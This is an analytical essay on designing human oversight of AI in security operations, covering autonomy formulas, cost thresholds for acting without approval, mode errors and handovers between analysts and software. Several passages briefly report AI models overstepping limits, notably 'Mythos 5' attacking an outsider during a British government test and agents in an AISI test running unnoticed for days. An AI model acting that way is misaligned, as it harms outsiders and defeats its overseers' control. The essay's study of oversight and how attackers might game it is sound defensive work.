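Engineers choose a layered system's oversight design when they build it. Malatji (2025), in *Augmented Intelligence Framework for Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming in Cybersecurity*, instead proposes choosing a design for each task as it arises. Malatji identifies six "paradigms" for dividing work between people and AI. Five are familiar: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-out-of-the-loop, human-in-command and coactive systems. The sixth, human-alongside-the-loop, combines human judgement with the efficiency of AI and is hard to distinguish from coactive work.

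The framework has five components:

1. The **decision-making matrix** takes the complexity, urgency and risk of a task and selects a paradigm.
2. The **paradigm allocation engine** assigns that paradigm to the task.
3. **Task-specific modules** adapt the framework to particular kinds of security work, such as threat detection or incident response.
4. The **feedback and learning system** uses results and people's corrections to improve later choices.
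5. The **interoperability framework** connects the other components to the security tools an organisation already has.

For the file server, the matrix might rate the decision to isolate as moderately complex, very urgent and very risky. Its urgency is a reason to let the software act, and its risk is a reason to ask a person. The published guidance doesn't settle the matter, because several paradigms suit the same work:

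| Kind of work | Suitable paradigms |
|---|---|
| Incident response | In the loop, in command, coactive |
| Threat detection | On the loop, out of the loop, coactive |
| Automated security operations | On the loop, out of the loop |
| Risk and compliance | In the loop, in command |
| Layered defence | In the loop, alongside the loop, coactive |
| Training users | Alongside the loop |

It is awkward to leave open the choice between on the loop and out of the loop, because it determines whether anyone can stop the software. "Incident response" is also too broad to be a single task, since it includes both reading a log and wiping a disk. Human-in-command doesn't belong on the same list as the others, because it is a higher level of control that can be combined with any of them.

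The allocation engine also needs oversight. If a person rates every task, urgent tasks have to wait. If software rates them, it decides how closely people watch other software, and an intruder can get an attack into the least supervised category by making it look routine. A company could reduce this danger by letting the engine add human oversight on its own but requiring a person's consent to remove any.

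Malatji's framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it. Malatji plans to compare detection accuracy and response times before and after organisations adopt it, run simulated ransomware and insider attacks, and then introduce it in stages at real organisations. A follow-up, *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025), matches four types of AI agent to the tasks in a widely used US government security framework and offers three degrees of autonomy. Malatji acknowledges that it also needs testing in live environments.

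### Adjusting autonomy by risk and trust

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, score a system's autonomy from 0 to 1 instead of choosing between paradigms. They divide the range into five levels, modelled on those used for self-driving cars. The last column below applies the strict terms to their descriptions.

| Level | Autonomy score | What the software does | Oversight design |
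|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing | Manual work |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares actions and waits for approval of critical ones | Human-in-the-loop for those actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks and refers exceptions | Human-on-the-loop |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handles whole incidents, which people audit later | Human-out-of-the-loop |

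Mohsin and colleagues use the terms less consistently. They class level 2 as human-on-the-loop, although the software waits for approval at that level, and they put "human-in-the-loop" in the title of level 3, where the software mostly acts without waiting for approval.

The score comes from this formula, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

*autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)*

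The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Trust has a formula of its own:

*trust = α₁ × explainability + α₂ × past performance + α₃ × (1 − uncertainty)*

The three weights in the trust score add up to 1. Suppose a company weights everything equally. Its software scores 0.5 for explainability, 0.6 for past performance and 0.6 for uncertainty, so trust is (0.5 + 0.6 + (1 − 0.6)) ÷ 3 = 0.5. Isolating the file server has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8, which average 0.7. The autonomy score is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

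That score falls in the gap between levels 2 and 3, where the software starts acting without prior approval. The ranges leave another gap above level 3, so a company would have to decide for itself which level applies to scores in either gap.

The formulas have more serious problems at the extremes. If trust is 1, autonomy is also 1, however dangerous the task. If trust is 0 but complexity and risk are both 0.2, autonomy is 0.8, so software nobody trusts may act without approval. This contradicts the framework's guidance that a high-autonomy task, such as blocking a known malicious address, requires high trust. The published limits also allow λ₁ and λ₂ to be 1 each, so the autonomy score for a complex, risky task with untrusted software can fall to −1, which is outside the scale.

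The trust formula also lets good explanations make up for bad results. Software with perfect explanations, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a past performance of 0.2 would get a trust score of 0.7. Mythos 5, the model that attacked an outsider during a British government test, gave plenty of reasons for its actions, and many of them were wrong. A company that used the formula should at least set a minimum for past performance that no explanation can offset.

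### CyberAlly's trial at a simulated port

Mohsin and colleagues illustrated their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, in exercises on a simulated seaport. Four attackers tried to falsify the readings of depth sensors that guide ships, take over a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt driverless trains. Ten defenders worked with CyberAlly through a chat channel.

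At first the defenders checked everything it produced. As they came to trust it, they let it do more, and in the later stages it isolated machines and blocked addresses by itself under set rules. The reported gains are large:

| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were false positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Mean time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
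| Share of tickets opened automatically | 10% | 75% |

These figures show that such an assistant can be useful, but they don't test the framework. Mohsin and colleagues report no values for complexity, risk or trust, so they apparently didn't use the formulas to decide what CyberAlly could do. There was also no parallel group of defenders working without it. The developers had trained it on two years of simulated incidents and data from five exercises of the same kind, so the port probably resembled its training data more than a real network would.

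Mohsin and colleagues do not quantify the errors that matter most for oversight. They call misclassifications "rare" without giving a count, and do not report how many real attacks the assistant filtered out with the false positives. The defenders sometimes reversed "unintended blocks", which suggests that supervision worked, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or how long each lasted. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers. On a real railway, a wrongful isolation might stop trains before anyone could reverse it.

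### Must human control fall as autonomy rises?

The framework contains one more equation, in which *H* is human control and *A* is autonomy:

*H = 1 − A*

Mohsin and colleagues offer this as a definition rather than a finding. Under this definition, people and software share a fixed amount of control, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The designers of coactive systems reject this assumption. They argue that software can become more capable and act more often by itself while people also gain more ways to see and change what it does.

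The equation is correct if *H* measures only the share of actions approved beforehand. Suppose a system takes 100 containment actions and an analyst approves 20 of them beforehand. The other 80 go ahead without approval, and the two shares add up to 1. If the analyst can also reverse 70 of those 80 before they do any harm, she can determine the outcome of 90 actions, although *H* is only 0.2. In a second system where she can't reverse any of the 80, she can determine only 20 outcomes, but *H* is still 0.2, so a designer who relied on the equation would see no difference between the two systems.

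People and machines can also lose control at the same time. During the CrowdStrike outage, the affected computers could not act on their own, and administrators could not control them remotely. Both can also have a good deal of control over the same task, as with the later IHMC robots, which carry out tasks on their own while their operators edit the remaining steps.

This refutes the equation as a general law, but doesn't show that autonomy and human control will usually rise together. An analyst who could reverse 70 actions may have time to look at only ten. Mohsin and colleagues could fairly reply that more automated actions leave a given staff less attention for each one. It is better to separately measure approval, the ability to reverse actions and the time available. Their trial would have been more informative if it had reported all three.

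### What an allocation rule must compute

None of these architectures includes an estimate of the harm from asking a person or from acting without asking. A simple rule for when to ask needs three quantities: the chance *p* that an attack is real, the harm *C* from a wrongful action, and the extra loss *L* from waiting for a person while a real attack continues.

If the software acts at once, it causes a needless loss only when there is no attack, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, the extra loss occurs only when the attack is real, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A justified isolation disrupts the business in either case, so that cost roughly cancels out. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which gives this threshold:

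*act at once if p > C ÷ (C + L)*

Here it is for two machines, with invented costs:

| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful isolation (*C*) | $500 | $400,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (*L*) | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | About 1% | About 67% |
| Expected loss at *p* = 30% if the software acts | $350 | $280,000 |
| Expected loss at *p* = 30% if it waits | $15,000 | $60,000 |

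So if the same alarm has a 30% chance of being real, the software should isolate the laptop immediately and ask a person about the server. If the chance is 80%, it should isolate both.

A 1% threshold for isolating the laptop can be justified on cost, even though about 99 of every 100 isolations near that threshold would be mistakes. At $500 each, those 99 mistakes cost $49,500, slightly less than one delayed response to a real attack. But this calculation leaves out how employees would react. People whose laptops are isolated every month for no reason will ask for exemptions, and a company that grants many exemptions loses the protection.

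Microsoft's 99% confidence figure for Defender can be read the same way, as a threshold for *p*. It would be right only if a wrongful action did 99 times as much harm as waiting, which is plausible for a hospital's drug-order server but not for most laptops. However, Microsoft doesn't know how large these harms would be for each customer, and it has to answer for mistakes at all of them, so its caution is understandable.

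The rule depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them can change the answer considerably:

- **The reviewer is always right.** Suppose the person who reviews the payment server's alarms wrongly approves 10% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of real attacks, and that a dismissed attack costs $2 million. Waiting then protects the company less, and the threshold drops from 67% to about 49%.
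- **The wait has a fixed length.** If the $200,000 loss reflects a wait of 20 minutes and the loss grows steadily, a wait of an hour costs $600,000. The threshold falls to 40%. In the earlier queueing example, the mean time to a decision rose by this much when arrivals increased from 12 to 14 alerts an hour.
- **A wrongful action has a fixed cost.** If a quicker way to reconnect the payment server cut the cost of a wrongful isolation to $100,000, the threshold would fall to about 33%.
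- **The software knows *p*.** A model that reports 80% when it is right only half the time would isolate the payment server in cases where it should ask.
- **The only options are to isolate or to wait.** Blocking one account while a person investigates may be cheaper than both.
- **Alarms are independent.** One faulty rule can isolate many machines at once, and the total harm may be much greater than the sum of separate mistakes.

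Reviewers also have limited time. Each case that the software refers to a person lengthens the queue for the others, so a rule that evaluates each alarm separately will refer too many. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts with limited capacity and finds that the best amount of human oversight lies between none and as much as possible. The result comes from simulations with illustrative numbers, so it supports this general pattern but not a particular staffing level.

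By this rule, Malatji's matrix at least includes the right factors, because urgency corresponds to *L* and risk partly to *C*. Mohsin and colleagues' formula has no term for urgency, so it gives the same autonomy score whether an intruder will take 27 seconds or two days to reach the next machine. Its single term for risk is also ambiguous. A payment server is risky to isolate and risky to leave under attack, and only the first risk is a reason to wait for a person. Security experts seem to recognise the difference. Roch (2024) reports in *Augmented Intelligence in Cybersecurity* that how much autonomy they would give an AI depends on factors including benefit, risk, context and trust.

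Few companies know *C* and *L* to within a factor of two, but they can still use the rule to check whether that uncertainty affects the answer. For the laptop it doesn't, since doubling *C* and halving *L* only raises the threshold to about 4%. For the payment server, the same changes raise it from 67% to about 89%, so the company should find out more about its costs before it lets software decide.

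### A record with an expiry date

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive and teacher, leaves the calculation to people and focuses on recording their decisions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) distinguishes an AI agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). Many teams have not written down either one. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

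The matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions. This is how a row for the file server might look:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | May read logs and block one account alone; needs approval to isolate a server |
| Accountable person | Head of security |
| Gate | The analyst on call approves or refuses each isolation and can reverse an account block |
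| Residual risk | Ransomware spreads while the analyst decides; blocking the account limits the damage |
| Reevaluation trigger | Two wrongful blocks in a quarter, or a new model version; expires on 1 March 2027 |

Zeltser sets autonomy separately for five classes of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. A summary for SANS, a security training organisation, lists the five levels of autonomy. At Manual, a person does everything. At Advisory, the AI recommends and a person acts. At Supervised, the AI acts after a person approves, and at Conditional it acts within limits while a person handles exceptions. At Independent, people only audit the AI afterwards. Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest, because the AI can then act without a person approving each action. Mohsin and colleagues' scale has a gap at the same step.

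Zeltser's main test is whether people can undo a mistake before the damage spreads. An agent that deletes phishing emails needs approval, because a wrong deletion may be permanent. If it quarantines them instead, an administrator can restore them, so the agent can work alone. In the cost threshold, the quarantine reduces *C*. The test gives less weight to *L*, so it can give the wrong result when an action is hard to undo and waiting is also very harmful, as when a Patriot crew faces a ballistic missile.

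The expiry date limits how long trust in an agent can outlast the model it was based on, a problem the other architectures largely neglect. In Mohsin and colleagues' formula, a good record raises trust indefinitely, even if a supplier replaces the model that produced it. The British government's experiments show how much a replacement can matter, because Anthropic's later models tried to attack outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 had. The next replacement could be worse. Zeltser treats a significant change of model as a reason to reopen the decision to grant autonomy, because that decision was based on the old model's performance.

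An agent can also lose autonomy through its own mistakes. One of Zeltser's example triggers is the wrongful removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter. A trigger should include the number of actions as well as the number of mistakes, because two mistakes in 20 removals is a much worse record than two in 10,000.

The matrix is a policy, so a row has no effect unless the company enforces it through the software's permission settings or a manual check. The company also has to decide what happens when a row expires. If nothing happens, the expiry date is only a reminder. If the agent loses all its permissions at midnight, the file server loses its protection when few people are at work. It would be safer to warn the accountable person a month ahead and, if nobody renews the row, require a person to approve the agent's actions, starting on a weekday morning when someone is there to do so.

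## What goes wrong when control passes between designs

A single incident can pass through several oversight designs within an hour. At each change, the software's permissions must match people's understanding of who may now do what. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, finds that the effects of giving AI more autonomy depend partly on how smoothly responsibility shifts.

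### One night at the file server

Suppose the ransomware is real this time, and the company lets its software contain attacks on its own until an analyst opens the incident. From then on, the software needs her approval to act. If she starts a joint investigation, either of them may act.

| Time | Event | Design in force | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The software detects the encryption and blocks the account behind it | Automatic containment | Nothing |
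| 2:03 | The analyst opens the incident | Human approval | She doesn't notice that the software can no longer act alone |
| 2:04 | The ransomware resumes under a second account, and the software requests permission to isolate the server | Human approval | She expects the software to deal with it |
| 2:09 | She finds the request and approves it | Human approval | She hasn't had time to check what depends on the server |
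| 2:12 | She starts a joint investigation and stops the malicious process | Joint investigation | An old isolation rule becomes active again |
| 2:16 | She reconnects the server so that the warehouse can load its packing lists | Joint investigation | The rule isolates the server again a minute later, but the ticket still lists it as connected |
| 3:00 | She returns the software to automatic operation | Automatic containment | Her corrections have changed how it behaves |

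Between 2:04 and 2:09 the company loses 20,000 files while the analyst and the software wait for each other. At 2:19 the packing line stops. No component has malfunctioned, and testing each design separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

### Misjudging the mode

The analyst's mistake at 2:04 is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode of a machine but is taken while the machine is in another. The best evidence on such errors comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 20 airline pilots to fly a one-hour route in a Boeing 737 simulator. Just before take-off, the pilots had to explain how they would abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which sets engine power, switched on.

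Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers back up to take-off power if the pilot pulls them down, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Sixteen of the 20 pilots missed this step. Three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. They knew the rule but had not applied it, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. Six of the 20 were new to the aircraft, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots also missed the step.

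The pilots also had trouble leaving a mode. During the final approach they had to explain how they would switch off the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to change course. Seven did not know how, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked.

Older automation changed mode only when a person told it to. Newer systems also change mode on reaching a target or to prevent something unsafe, and the same input can have different effects depending on the system's state. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, which put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

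The analyst made a similar input when she opened the incident at 2:03. She meant to read about the attack, but opening the incident also took away the software's authority to stop it. The comparison has limits, because the pilots were describing what they would do, and an analyst's screen has more room than a cockpit display for a plain message. She could still miss that message, though, because she opened the incident to read about the attack.

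### Catching up after a handover

Even if the analyst had known the mode, she could not have made a good decision at 2:04. The change of mode had moved the decision to her from software that had been tracking the attack, and she had just arrived. In the earlier example she needed four minutes to understand an alert, so if she started at 2:03, she could not judge the isolation request before 2:07. By then the ransomware would have encrypted another 12,000 files.

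People can be slow to notice a failure, and so to recover from it, even when they are watching the display. In a flight simulator, Sarter and Woods switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related indicators disappeared from the display, but some pilots who were looking straight at it took several minutes to notice. The researchers did not time the delays precisely, so the result gives only a rough idea of how slow people can be.

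*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. People lose awareness when they only watch, as the Patriot crews did. A company that improves its software should therefore expect its operators to take over less often but to find it harder when they do.

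The analyst's late start also explains the hasty approval at 2:09. By then she knew that files were disappearing and that isolation would stop the loss. She did not know about the warehouse program, and another 4,000 files would have disappeared each minute while she investigated. Approving at once was probably the right choice, but it created the problem she tried to fix at 2:16.

### Opposing orders from a person and a rule

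The aborted take-off is also a case of opposing orders, since the pilot pulls the levers back while the autothrottle pushes them forward. The pilot's action takes effect only above 64 knots; below that speed, the autothrottle overrides it.

The old rule isolates any server on which more than 10,000 files have changed in the past half hour. The ransomware on the file server stopped at 2:09, but the rule still counts changes made since 1:47, including the 20,000 files the ransomware changed. It will keep isolating the server until about 2:36, however often the analyst reconnects it based on current activity.

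Software without a memory of earlier decisions is especially prone to overriding an analyst's correction. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested defence agents on a simulated network. The agents were "stateless and deterministic", so the same input always produced the same action. If an analyst reversed the action and the evidence stayed the same, such an agent would repeat it.

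The analyst may not know where the opposing order comes from. Prinos and Brush (2026) observe in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that leading products for protecting computers now contain autonomous AI components that work alongside the customer's policies and increasingly replace them. An analyst who searches her company's rules for the cause of the second isolation might find nothing, because a component controlled by the supplier made the decision.

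### Two records of the same incident

At 2:17 the security software shows the server as isolated, but the ticket shows it as connected. When the packing line stops, the warehouse manager calls the help desk, where staff check the ticket and start looking for a fault in the warehouse program. Albanese and colleagues list poorly integrated tools among the main problems of security operations centres.

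If a ticket copies its information from another tool every five minutes, it is out of date for an average of two and a half minutes after each change. That hardly matters for a server that someone isolates once and reconnects the next day, but if a person and a rule reverse each other's actions every five minutes, the ticket is wrong about half the time.

Two tools can also show different records of the same attack. One might list only the account that the software blocked at 2:00, while another lists the second account too. An analyst on the next shift who trusted the shorter list could close the incident while the intruder's second account was still active.

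An AI-written summary for the next shift may add errors of its own. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* found that such summaries left out critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. Newer models probably do better. The study also found that analysts who wrote summaries with a model produced more readable ones with less effort, so the main danger is passing on a summary that nobody has checked.

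### Software that changes after feedback

During the joint investigation, the analyst told the software to ignore the finance team's archive jobs. At 3:00 she hands control back and expects the software to behave as it did at 2:00. But she approved the exception without being shown its consequences, and it may be too broad, like the one for the backup provider in the Sol example. If so, an intruder could use the archive account undisturbed.

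Gagan Bansal and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that updating software can make it more accurate but make the team of analyst and software perform worse. Suppose the software judges 100 alarms and gets ten wrong, all of them triggered by backup jobs. The analyst has learned this, so she checks every backup alarm and corrects all ten errors. After an update, the software gets only five wrong, but these are scattered among the alarms she has learned to trust. She keeps checking the backup alarms and misses all five, so the team's error rate rises from zero to 5% even though the software's has halved.

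| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts by the software | 10 | 5 |
| Of these, the analyst catches | 10 | 0 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 5 |

A company can check for this before installing an update by running the old and new versions on the same past alarms and counting how many of the old version's correct verdicts the new version also gets right. Here it gets 85 out of 90 right, or 94%. The company can then show the analysts the five it gets wrong.

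In *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates*, Flathmann and McNeese report an experiment in which 60 participants actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. The analyst would probably also learn the new pattern of errors if she saw dozens of alarms a day and found out which verdicts were wrong. She has far less chance to learn how an update has changed containment if the software isolates a server only five times a year.

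### Research on changing autonomy during an incident

In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2023) studied what people think of AI teammates whose autonomy changes during the response to a cyber incident. They surveyed 103 participants using ten short scenarios about the AI's level of autonomy, then interviewed 22 of the participants about how such changes would affect a team's performance and cohesion.

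According to the study, designers can set the level of autonomy for each stage of the work, depending on how formal the team's procedures are and how predictable its tasks are. Where the procedures are well defined, a designer can decide the level in advance and let it change automatically. Less defined work needs more human oversight. At the file server, blocking an account suits automatic action because it follows a fixed procedure, but finding out how the intruder got in needs more human oversight.

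This is a sensible way to choose the levels, and it adds a consideration that the allocation rules in the previous section mostly lack. But it hands control to the analyst when the work stops being routine, which is just when the incident becomes hard to understand. Incidents also don't always move through their stages in order. At 2:04 the company was back to containment while the analyst was still reading about the first outbreak.

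*Adapt and Overcome* also calls it vital for agents to adapt dynamically, in a human-like way. That may suit a team that knows its agent well, but people also need to know what mode the agent is in, and dynamic adaptation can make that harder to tell. A colleague who takes over a task usually says so, and software has to do the same. The study asked participants for their views of imagined situations, so it cannot show whether they would have noticed a change of mode during a real attack.

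Allyson Hauptman, the US Army cyber officer who led the study, reviews later work in *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), including research in which performance improved drastically when teams could change an agent's autonomy. She also warns that agents can add to people's workload and stress if they need too much oversight or behave unexpectedly. Most research on human-AI teams comes from games or low-risk settings, where a bad handover has minor consequences.

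Recent experiments in simulated network defence mostly compare people with software. In the 2026 cyber-range evaluation, the human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts, which kept the overall cost of their defence low. That is a good reason to let people review drastic actions, but it doesn't show how well they would do so if they took over halfway through an attack.

In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 software and IT services workers each defended a simulated network against an automated attacker for 40 rounds, choosing one point to protect in each round. They had no AI teammate, so control never changed hands. The researchers caution that 40 rounds cannot replace a long-term evaluation in a working security operations centre.

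For a direct test, researchers would give two groups of analysts the same attack and the same software, and change the mode halfway through for only one group. They would measure how long each group took to make its next correct decision, and ask the analysts at intervals who was currently allowed to isolate the server.

### One record of state and authority

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes, which Sarter and Woods list first. They add that designers often face pressure in the other direction, because customers want different things and no single mode is best in all circumstances. A company that needs several modes can at least keep one record of what is happening and who may act. For the file server at 2:04, it might contain:

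| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Server | Connected; files changing again since 2:04 |
| Actions so far | Software blocked the first account at 2:00 |
| Who may isolate the server | The analyst only, since 2:03 |
| Waiting for a decision | Request to isolate, made at 2:04 |
| Next automatic change | None |

The third and fourth entries would have prevented the five-minute wait if the analyst had looked at them. Entries should come directly from the tools that carry out the actions, because a summary written by a language model could leave out the pending request. Every tool also has to read the record before it acts. If the old isolation rule belongs to a product that cannot do this, the rule will still isolate the server at 2:17, and the record will show the isolation accurately but not prevent it.

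Relying on a single record also creates a single point of failure. An intruder who can alter it can mislead everyone at once, whereas altering one of two separate records would leave a mismatch between them. The company therefore needs to protect the record as carefully as the server and keep an unaltered log from which staff can rebuild it.

### Handover messages

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls for defence software on vehicles and other machines to be designed with a clear protocol for passing responsibility to a remote control centre and back. If the software and the centre work at the same time, they also need a protocol to keep their actions from interfering with each other.

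A good rule is that control passes only when the receiver accepts it. Under this rule, the software would have messaged the analyst at 2:03 and kept its authority until she confirmed that she was ready. It could then have isolated the server within fifteen seconds of the second outbreak, limiting the loss to 1,000 files instead of 20,000. The packing line would still have been in danger, and that danger would have begun five minutes sooner.

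The message has to be short. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), participants set up a small simulated network with an AI teammate, moving the cables while the AI configured the devices. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less. This suggests that a longer message won't necessarily reassure the person who receives it. It doesn't justify withholding information, because trust is not the same as good judgement and nobody was attacking the network. The analyst needs to see what has changed and what is waiting for her, with the reasons one click away.

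Kott also notes that sophisticated malware may disrupt or fake a machine's communications as one of its first steps. A forged message that an analyst has taken over could stop the software from acting just when the server needs it. The software should therefore check that each message is authentic, and let the analyst's authority lapse if her console stops responding. If the software waits two minutes before resuming control, the ransomware can encrypt 8,000 files in that time. A shorter wait reduces that loss, but makes it more likely that a brief network fault takes control away from an analyst who is still working.

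### Precedence and limits on switching

A fixed order of precedence determines in advance whose command applies. A company might rank the analyst's latest command above every automatic rule. When she reconnects the server at 2:16, the isolation rule would stop applying to it for, say, fifteen minutes, long enough for the warehouse to load its lists.

If she is wrong and the ransomware is still running, 60,000 files are lost in those fifteen minutes. A better version lets the rule override her only on evidence newer than her order. Files changed before 2:16 would no longer count, but another 1,000 changed after 2:16 would trigger isolation again. Precedence rules cannot distinguish the analyst from an intruder who has stolen her password, so an order that switches off protection for many machines should need a second person's approval.

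Frequent switching between modes is itself a problem. The payment server in the previous section had a threshold of 67%, above which the software should act without waiting for a person. Suppose its estimate that an attack is real goes from 66% to 68%, 65%, 69% and back to 66% within five minutes. The software would gain authority to act twice and lose it twice, too often for any analyst to keep track.

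Engineers usually solve this with two thresholds. The software might gain authority above 75% and lose it below 60%, so the same five readings would cause no change. But at 74% it would still wait for approval, with an expected loss of $148,000 compared with $104,000 if it acted. The additional expected loss of $44,000 may be acceptable if constant switching would otherwise leave the analyst unsure who is in charge.

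### Rehearsing the changes

Rehearsal addresses the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods found, because it makes people apply a rule under realistic conditions instead of reciting it. They recommend concentrating on difficult situations that rarely occur, since people already get enough practice with routine ones. A security team that already practises by isolating test machines could add a change of mode halfway through an exercise, and run it at night as well as during the day.

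Analysts' skills fade without practice. If 12 analysts take turns leading a monthly rehearsal, each leads only one a year, and the supplier may update the software many times in between. It would help to schedule extra rehearsals after any update that changes when the software acts alone, and to base them on cases that the old and new versions handle differently.

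## Trade-offs when the designs conflict

Better alerts and faster repairs would have prevented many of the failures in these cases. Other trade-offs between the designs remain no matter how good the engineering is, and the right choice depends on how much time people have and what they can undo.

| Case | If nobody steps in | Time available | Can people undo it? | Decisions per person | Evidence about the case |
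|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage with the Companion | The ticket stays open | 29 minutes before an average intruder spreads | A closed ticket, yes; the spread of a missed attack, often not | 108 tickets among six analysts in three months | One centre, studied by the tool's builders |
| AI-found software flaws | The flaw stays in the code | 90 days before publication, falling to 30 or 45 in 2027 | A patch, yes; publication, no | 45 reports to one project, curl | Anthropic's counts, which outsiders can barely check |
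| Patriot in automatic mode, 2003 | The battery fires | A minute or less | Only by aborting the missile in flight | 11 targets among all US units in 30 days | Official inquiries, partly classified |
| Microsoft Defender | It contains the device or account | Minutes to days, depending on what the outage stops | Yes, in a few clicks | Probably few at any one company | Microsoft's own figures |
| CrowdStrike's July 2024 update | The update reaches every customer | Almost none once a computer has loaded the file | At first only by hand on crashed computers | 10 to 12 updates a day for the whole company | Published technical analysis and testimony to Congress |
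| AI agents in the AISI test | The agents carry on | Up to three days passed before anyone noticed | Accounts and code, yes; messages people had read, no | 122 runs, with nobody watching live | Detailed logs and repeated replays |
| Joint investigation in Sol | Depends on the policy | Not measured | Depends on the action | Not measured | No test of the framework |

The best evidence comes from failures, because failures get investigated. A supervisor who vetoes a wrong action rarely leaves a published record, so the table probably understates how well supervision works.

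### When the person does not answer

If an analyst doesn't answer a request, the software can wait or act without her. It can't tell whether she is still thinking or is away. Suppose she takes four minutes on average to answer when she is at her desk, with response times distributed as in the queueing example, and is away 10% of the time. After four minutes of silence, the chance that she is away is 23%. After 12 minutes it is 69%, but by then the ransomware has encrypted 48,000 files. A button marked "I'm looking at this" would show sooner whether she is there, but someone still has to decide whether the software should wait or act when nobody presses it.

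A company can use the cost threshold to choose between designs if it knows its costs, and the cases as a rough guide if it doesn't. Holding for human approval suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as merging a patch or letting an AI agent contact an outsider. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, takes this approach with weapons. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended, it must break off or get further instructions before continuing.

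Acting without waiting for a person suits a laptop with signs of ransomware, a ballistic missile heading for a base, and machines that no person can reach. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) proposes software agents for unreachable machines, such as a military vehicle that has to keep radio silence or loses its connection during an attack. Theron and colleagues would leave less critical, connected systems to security operations centres and give autonomous defences to communications and weapon systems in combat. A hospital might do the reverse and require human approval for actions on its critical drug-order server, but it can put someone on call. The proposed agents could still ask for human help, switch to a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy themselves. In 2018 they were a concept, and NATO had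 nothing like them.

An intruder who knows the default can exploit it. If the software waits for approval, he can attack at night or flood the reviewer's queue with decoys. If it acts without approval, he can imitate ransomware on the payment server so that the software isolates the server and stops the company's payments. A designer should therefore ask which outcome an attacker would want. Isolating a document archive hinders a thief, but isolating a payment server may cause the disruption an extortionist wants.

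### Attention and practice

Automating routine decisions gives analysts more time for the remaining ones but less practice at making decisions. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more requests, which is a reason to ask people less often. But people who are asked too rarely get too little practice, as with the Patriot crews, who had almost no real decisions to make.

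Routine cases also teach people what normal activity looks like. The university analysts had presumably learned from routine tickets which odd-looking tools students use regularly. If software had closed those tickets from the start, a new analyst would have had no way to learn this.

A company can have analysts use some of the time that automation saves to practice. If software takes over 57 of an analyst's 60 daily reviews, at four minutes each, it frees three hours and 48 minutes, and a fifth of that would cover 11 practice cases a day. However, the company probably bought the software to save that time. An analyst who knows that some alerts are planted for practice may also mistake a real attack for a drill.

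There is some evidence for keeping people only on decisions they make better than software, but a company that does this removes their practice at the tasks they would have to take over if the software failed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together improved results where the AI was no better than the person and worsened them where the AI was better.

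Comparing a human-AI pair with the AI alone doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. If a person and an AI together get 83% of cases right, and a better AI gets 95% alone but 90% with the person, the new pair scores five points lower than the better AI alone but still makes fewer mistakes than the old pair.

### Who decided, and who takes the blame

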